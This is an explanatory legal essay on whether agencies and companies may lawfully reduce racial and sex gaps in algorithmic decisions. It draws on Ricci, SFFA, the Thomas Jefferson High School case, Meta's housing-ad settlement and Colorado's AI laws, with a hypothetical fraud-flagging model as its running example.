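Under the city's rules, only the top scorers could fill the open posts, and none of them was Black. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results and others if it didn't, and the city threw the results out. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had spent more than $1,000 to buy study materials and pay a neighbor to read them onto tape. He and other white and Hispanic firefighters sued.

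Five justices ruled for them under Title VII. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the city had rejected the results because the top scorers were white, and that its good intentions did not change this. The city said it feared a disparate-impact suit from Black and Hispanic candidates. Kennedy held that such a fear could excuse a race-based decision only if the employer had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose.

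Kennedy borrowed this standard from constitutional cases about remedies for past discrimination, as a compromise between the two sides. The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never justify intentional discrimination, but Congress had forbidden both, and Kennedy wanted to give effect to both bans. The city argued that a good-faith belief should be enough, but Kennedy thought this would encourage employers to discard sound tests at the slightest sign of a gap.

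The Black pass rate on New Haven's lieutenant exam was 54% of the white rate, far below the four-fifths guideline. But the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap, and it had little evidence of either. It never asked the consultants for their technical report on the exams. Its lawyers later suggested that the oral exam could have counted for 70% of the score instead of 40%, but they had no evidence that this would have identified good officers equally well. Kennedy added that changing the weights could have violated Title VII's separate ban on adjusting test scores by race.

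Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, answered that nobody had a vested right to promotion. She would have required only good cause to doubt the exams.

Kennedy did allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Once candidates have relied on the rules, employers may not discard the results without strong evidence.

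The decision did not settle what the Constitution allows. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law itself violates equal protection, because it makes employers look at racial outcomes and act on them. In his view, an employer who avoids a quota but designs its hiring to reach the same result still discriminates, "just one step up the chain." Under that reasoning, the agency's choice of the second model could be unconstitutional, as could any separate thresholds.

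### Why separate thresholds are so risky

Harvard and the University of North Carolina considered each applicant's race as one factor among many. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Supreme Court held that both admissions programs were unlawful. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and that favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others when places are limited. An appeals court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by about 11%.

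Roberts wrote that, outside university admissions, the Court's precedents recognized only two compelling reasons for government to act on race. One is to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The other is to avoid serious and imminent danger, such as a race riot in a prison.

The benefits agency would have to rely on the remedial reason to defend separate thresholds. It must identify unlawful discrimination and show that a cutoff of 80 for group B is a narrow remedy for it. Flag rates of 5% and 10% are not enough to establish that discrimination. The applicant in group A with a score of 75 would be treated worse than one in group B with the same score, even though raising group B's threshold would not lead to any additional investigations in group A.

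Congress has mostly settled this question for employment tests. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden using different cutoff scores on these tests, or otherwise altering their results, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

### A neutral rule with diversity in view

In *SFFA*, the Court said much less about rules that treat everyone alike but aim at a racial result. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a selective public school in Virginia, had such a rule. In 2019, 71.5% of its students were Asian American. The next year it admitted ten or fewer Black students.

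The county school board then dropped the standardized tests. It reserved places for 1.5% of the eighth graders at each local middle school, and gave weight to factors such as low family income or attendance at a school that had rarely sent students to TJ. Evaluators did not see applicants' names, race or sex, but several board members had said openly that they wanted more Black and Hispanic students.

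A parents' group sued, and a trial judge found that the policy discriminated against Asian Americans. Their share of offers had been between 65% and 75% in the previous five years, and it fell to 54% under the new rule. In the Fourth Circuit's *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), two of three appeals judges reversed that ruling. They compared the groups with each other under the new policy:

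| Group | Share of applicants | Share of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 48.6% | 54.4% |
| White | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| Hispanic | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| Black | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Multiracial or other | 6.6% | 4.9% |

Asian American applicants still had the highest success rate, so the majority found no disparate impact on them. Judge Robert King agreed with the board that using the old results as a baseline would turn those results into a permanent quota.

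The majority also found no discriminatory purpose. The board may have foreseen that admitting more Black and Hispanic students would leave fewer places for Asian Americans, but under *Feeney*, foreseeing a harm is different from wanting it. King added that the Supreme Court had "consistently declined to find constitutionally suspect" the use of neutral means to increase diversity.

Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) urged the Supreme Court to take the case, quoting the warning in *SFFA* that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." The Court declined in February 2024, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. In his dissent in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2024), which Justice Clarence Thomas joined, Alito called the appeals court's reasoning "patently incorrect and dangerous" and objected that it would permit deliberate discrimination as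 long as it was not too severe.

Alito has a point about the comparison, because a board that hated a successful group could sharply cut that group's share of places and still leave it doing better than everyone else. But the judges also separately found no evidence that the board wanted to harm Asian Americans, so the ruling did not depend on the comparison alone.

The two methods also lead to different results for the agency's second model. It flags 5.5% of group A and 8% of group B, so it still burdens A less than B, but it raises A's rate from 5% under the old model. The agency would say it wanted fewer flags in B and accepted more in A as a side effect. That defense should work in the Fourth Circuit but is less secure elsewhere. A model that lowered B's rate without raising A's would be much safer, and the auditor should look for one before recommending a model that shifts flags from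 one group to the other.

### Before and after the model goes live

*Ricci* interprets an employment statute, but its reasoning suggests that the best time for the agency to compare models is before launch. At that point no applicant has received a result, and the agency can choose the model with the smallest gap from several that meet its goals.

Once the model is in use, the agency has several ways to respond to a gap:

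- **Change the model for future applications.** The TJ board did something similar when it rewrote the rules for the next class. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues that *Ricci* protects the settled expectations of people who have already taken the test, and so permits changes that apply only to later applicants.
- **Rerun old applications through the new model.** At least 40 people in group A whom the agency had cleared would then get flags. They would resemble the New Haven firefighters, although nobody studies for months to pass a fraud check.
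- **Cancel flags for group B only.** This would be an explicit racial classification.

A safer way to help people already flagged is to give all 600 a fresh review without telling caseworkers each applicant's group. Group B would benefit disproportionately because it has one-third of the flags, and nobody in group A would lose anything.

The strong-basis defense would probably help an employer more than it would help the agency. An employer whose auditor has found an equally accurate hiring model with a smaller gap has the kind of evidence that New Haven lacked. The agency may have no disparate-impact liability to avoid, now that several federal departments have removed it from their rules on funded programs. In that case, it would need to rely on a state statute or give a different reason for the change.

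If the audit shows that the model works badly for group B because that group's wage records are incomplete, the agency can replace the model for that reason. A decision to repair faulty data is much easier to defend than a decision to reach a particular racial balance, even if both lead to the same model.

### Putting the gap into the training

Training normally searches for the weights that produce the fewest errors. A developer can add a penalty for unequal results, so that the search minimizes:

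total = error rate + μ × gap

The developer chooses μ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The agency's current model makes mistakes on 4.8% of applications and has a gap of 5 percentage points. Suppose another set of weights would give an error rate of 5% and a gap of 2 points. If μ is zero, the current model wins. If μ is 0.1, the totals are:

current model: 0.048 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.053

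alternative: 0.050 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.052

The agency now chooses the alternative model. The finished model does not need to know any applicant's group, but it makes 20 more mistakes per 10,000 applications, which the agency has accepted to reduce a racial gap. A group A applicant whom the new model wrongly flags could present the value of μ as written evidence of a racial aim.

The "colorblinding" correction that Yang and Dobbie tested also uses race in training, but only to stop other inputs from standing in for race. It doesn't aim for a gap of any particular size and might even widen the gap. A court that accepts their distinction between training on race and scoring people by race could uphold both methods. But in *Callais*, the Supreme Court refused to count alternative electoral maps that challengers drew using race, which suggests that the current Court would be suspicious of both.

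### How scholars read the cases

The law professor Pauline Kim argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* does not stop an employer from auditing a model and changing it for future applicants. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she argued that many writers wrongly assume every race-aware technique is affirmative action that needs a special justification. Building a model involves many choices, and developers can consider race in some of them without disadvantaging anyone because of race. In her view, only techniques that do disadvantage someone because of race would need the special justification.

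In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were less confident that courts would agree, and warned that judges might treat common fairness techniques as illegal racial preferences. They thought the best defense was in cases on government contracting, which let a public body use race to remedy discrimination it can document. The body would have to estimate how much of a gap its own discrimination had caused, and correct only that much. This test is demanding, but it has survived *SFFA* better than defenses that rely on diversity.

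In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent concluded that civil rights statutes and the Constitution both left some room for race-aware design, though he recommended looking for formally neutral methods. Bent, Kim, Ho and Xiang all wrote before *SFFA*. The later Harvard Law Review chapter reads that decision narrowly, as a ban on accepting or rejecting particular applicants by race. On that reading, an institution may still drop a practice that disadvantages a group, provided the change applies only to future applicants.

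Scalia, Alito and the 21 states, by contrast, think a decision made for its racial effects is discrimination, whatever form it takes and whenever it happens. An advantage of this view is that it treats all racial motives alike. But taken to its limit, it would discourage audits, because if one showed that a model was failing Black applicants, repairing the model for that reason would be risky. Kim's approach avoids that result and fits Kennedy's passage on test design. It is most persuasive when the fairer model is just as accurate, because anyone who loses under the new model had no better claim to be judged by the old one.

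### When the gap is between women and men

A government body has more freedom to use sex than race to correct a gap, because courts apply intermediate scrutiny to sex classifications. In *Califano v. Webster* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a Social Security formula that let women exclude more low-earning years than men from the calculation of their retirement benefits. The Court accepted this as compensation for discrimination that had kept women's wages down. Later decisions require an "exceedingly persuasive" justification, so an agency would need evidence of a particular disadvantage and a correction that fits it.

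Employers have less freedom to adjust for sex, because Title VII's ban on separate cutoff scores covers sex too. Fitness tests are a partial exception. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit considered an FBI test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It held that different numbers are lawful if they reflect physical differences and demand the same level of fitness from both sexes. Physical differences do not similarly explain gaps between men and women in fraud scores or résumé ratings.

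### Correcting Facebook's housing advertisements

The Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed ads for homes in mostly Black zip codes to Black Facebook users, and ads for homes in mostly white zip codes to white users. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to correct this gap by building a Variance Reduction System, which *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes as a second algorithm that rebalances the results of the first.

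The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with all the users who were eligible to see it. If the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race, it adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. Under targets the parties announced in January 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10% by the end of that year for 91.7% of covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

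Meta's system goes further than choosing a neutral model, because it keeps responding to the demographic results while it runs. An opponent could call this racial balancing. Meta's best answer would be that the benchmark is each advertisement's eligible audience, not a fixed quota. Showing an advertisement to one more person also harms other users very little, whereas moving a fraud flag from one applicant to another harms the second applicant.

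The settlement is weak authority for a government agency. No court ruled that the method was lawful, the Equal Protection Clause does not bind Meta, and the parties agreed on it before *SFFA*.

### Colorado's duty of care

By 2026, the Justice Department was arguing that a state violates equal protection if it requires companies to prevent this kind of gap. It was challenging Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law on AI systems that make or help make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other services.

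The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Deployers also had to set up risk management programs and assess their systems' effects. The definition excluded using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

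xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), this was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

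The Justice Department (2026) objected to both the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and the diversity exception. Its complaint, as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, argued that a system's results will "inevitably include disparities" and that companies that fear liability will adjust their systems to eliminate the disparities, so the law in effect makes them use race and sex. This is Scalia's argument from *Ricci* applied to software. The department also claimed that the exception "expressly authorizes intentional differential treatment," as quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2026).

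### Answers to the Justice Department

Colorado has not had to answer in court, because the parties agreed to suspend the case's deadlines on the day the government joined. The replies below are inferences from earlier cases.

Reasonable care does not require equal results, so a company could meet the duty by testing its system, repairing poor data or removing an input that adds nothing, without setting a different threshold for anyone. *Ricci* expressly allows employers to consider fairness when they design a test. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), Justice Kennedy's opinion for the Court upheld disparate-impact claims about housing but warned that they must not push defendants into numerical quotas. A court could interpret Colorado's duty in the same limited way instead of striking it down.

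The department's argument would also apply beyond Colorado, because if a duty to prevent unjustified disparities compels discrimination, then so does Title VII's disparate-impact rule. Scalia was willing to consider that conclusion, but no majority of the Supreme Court has adopted it, and it would be a bold step for a trial judge to adopt it before the Court does.

The government has a fair point that a company that cannot tell how large a gap is lawful may decide that zero is safest and use group thresholds to reach it. Clearer rules on how a company can justify a remaining gap could reduce this pressure.

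The diversity exception is harder to defend because it was a state rule that treated some racial purposes better than others, and *SFFA* left states little room for such rules. That problem remains even though the exception compelled no one to act, covered only efforts to widen a pool, and could not excuse a company from federal civil rights law. A court could have struck down the exception and kept the duty of care.

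### The stay and the replacement law

No court has had to choose between these arguments. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, would not enforce the law while xAI prepared a request for an injunction. The order protects any conduct from enforcement if it occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. It also covers any replacement law the legislature passed in the same session.

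In May, the legislature passed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law before it took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the new version dropped the duty of care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the duty to report to the attorney general. EPIC regretted the loss of these protections and noted that some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot.

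The new law mainly governs what companies tell people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a deployer must give notice when it uses an automated system in important decisions, including those about public benefits. After an adverse decision, it must describe the system's role and the person's rights. People can ask to correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider the decision. None of these rules requires a deployer to measure or reduce racial gaps.

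Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's other civil rights laws. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that when an automated system leads to a discrimination claim, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. A bank that bought a lending model might therefore still want an audit to learn whether the model has a problem and whether the vendor caused it.

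Companies that correct gaps may also face pressure under consumer protection law. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that on July 1 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could count as an unfair or deceptive practice. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning covered companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The proposal seems hard to apply to a lender that switches to an equally accurate scoring model, since nobody has received a less accurate answer.

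SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Weiser's office published draft rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 more months to comply. xAI has until 28 days after the final rules to request its injunction and, if necessary, rewrite its complaint. By mid-November, the docket showed no such request and no ruling on the merits. If xAI goes ahead, it will have to explain how SB 26-189, which covers notices, corrections and human review, compels anyone to discriminate.
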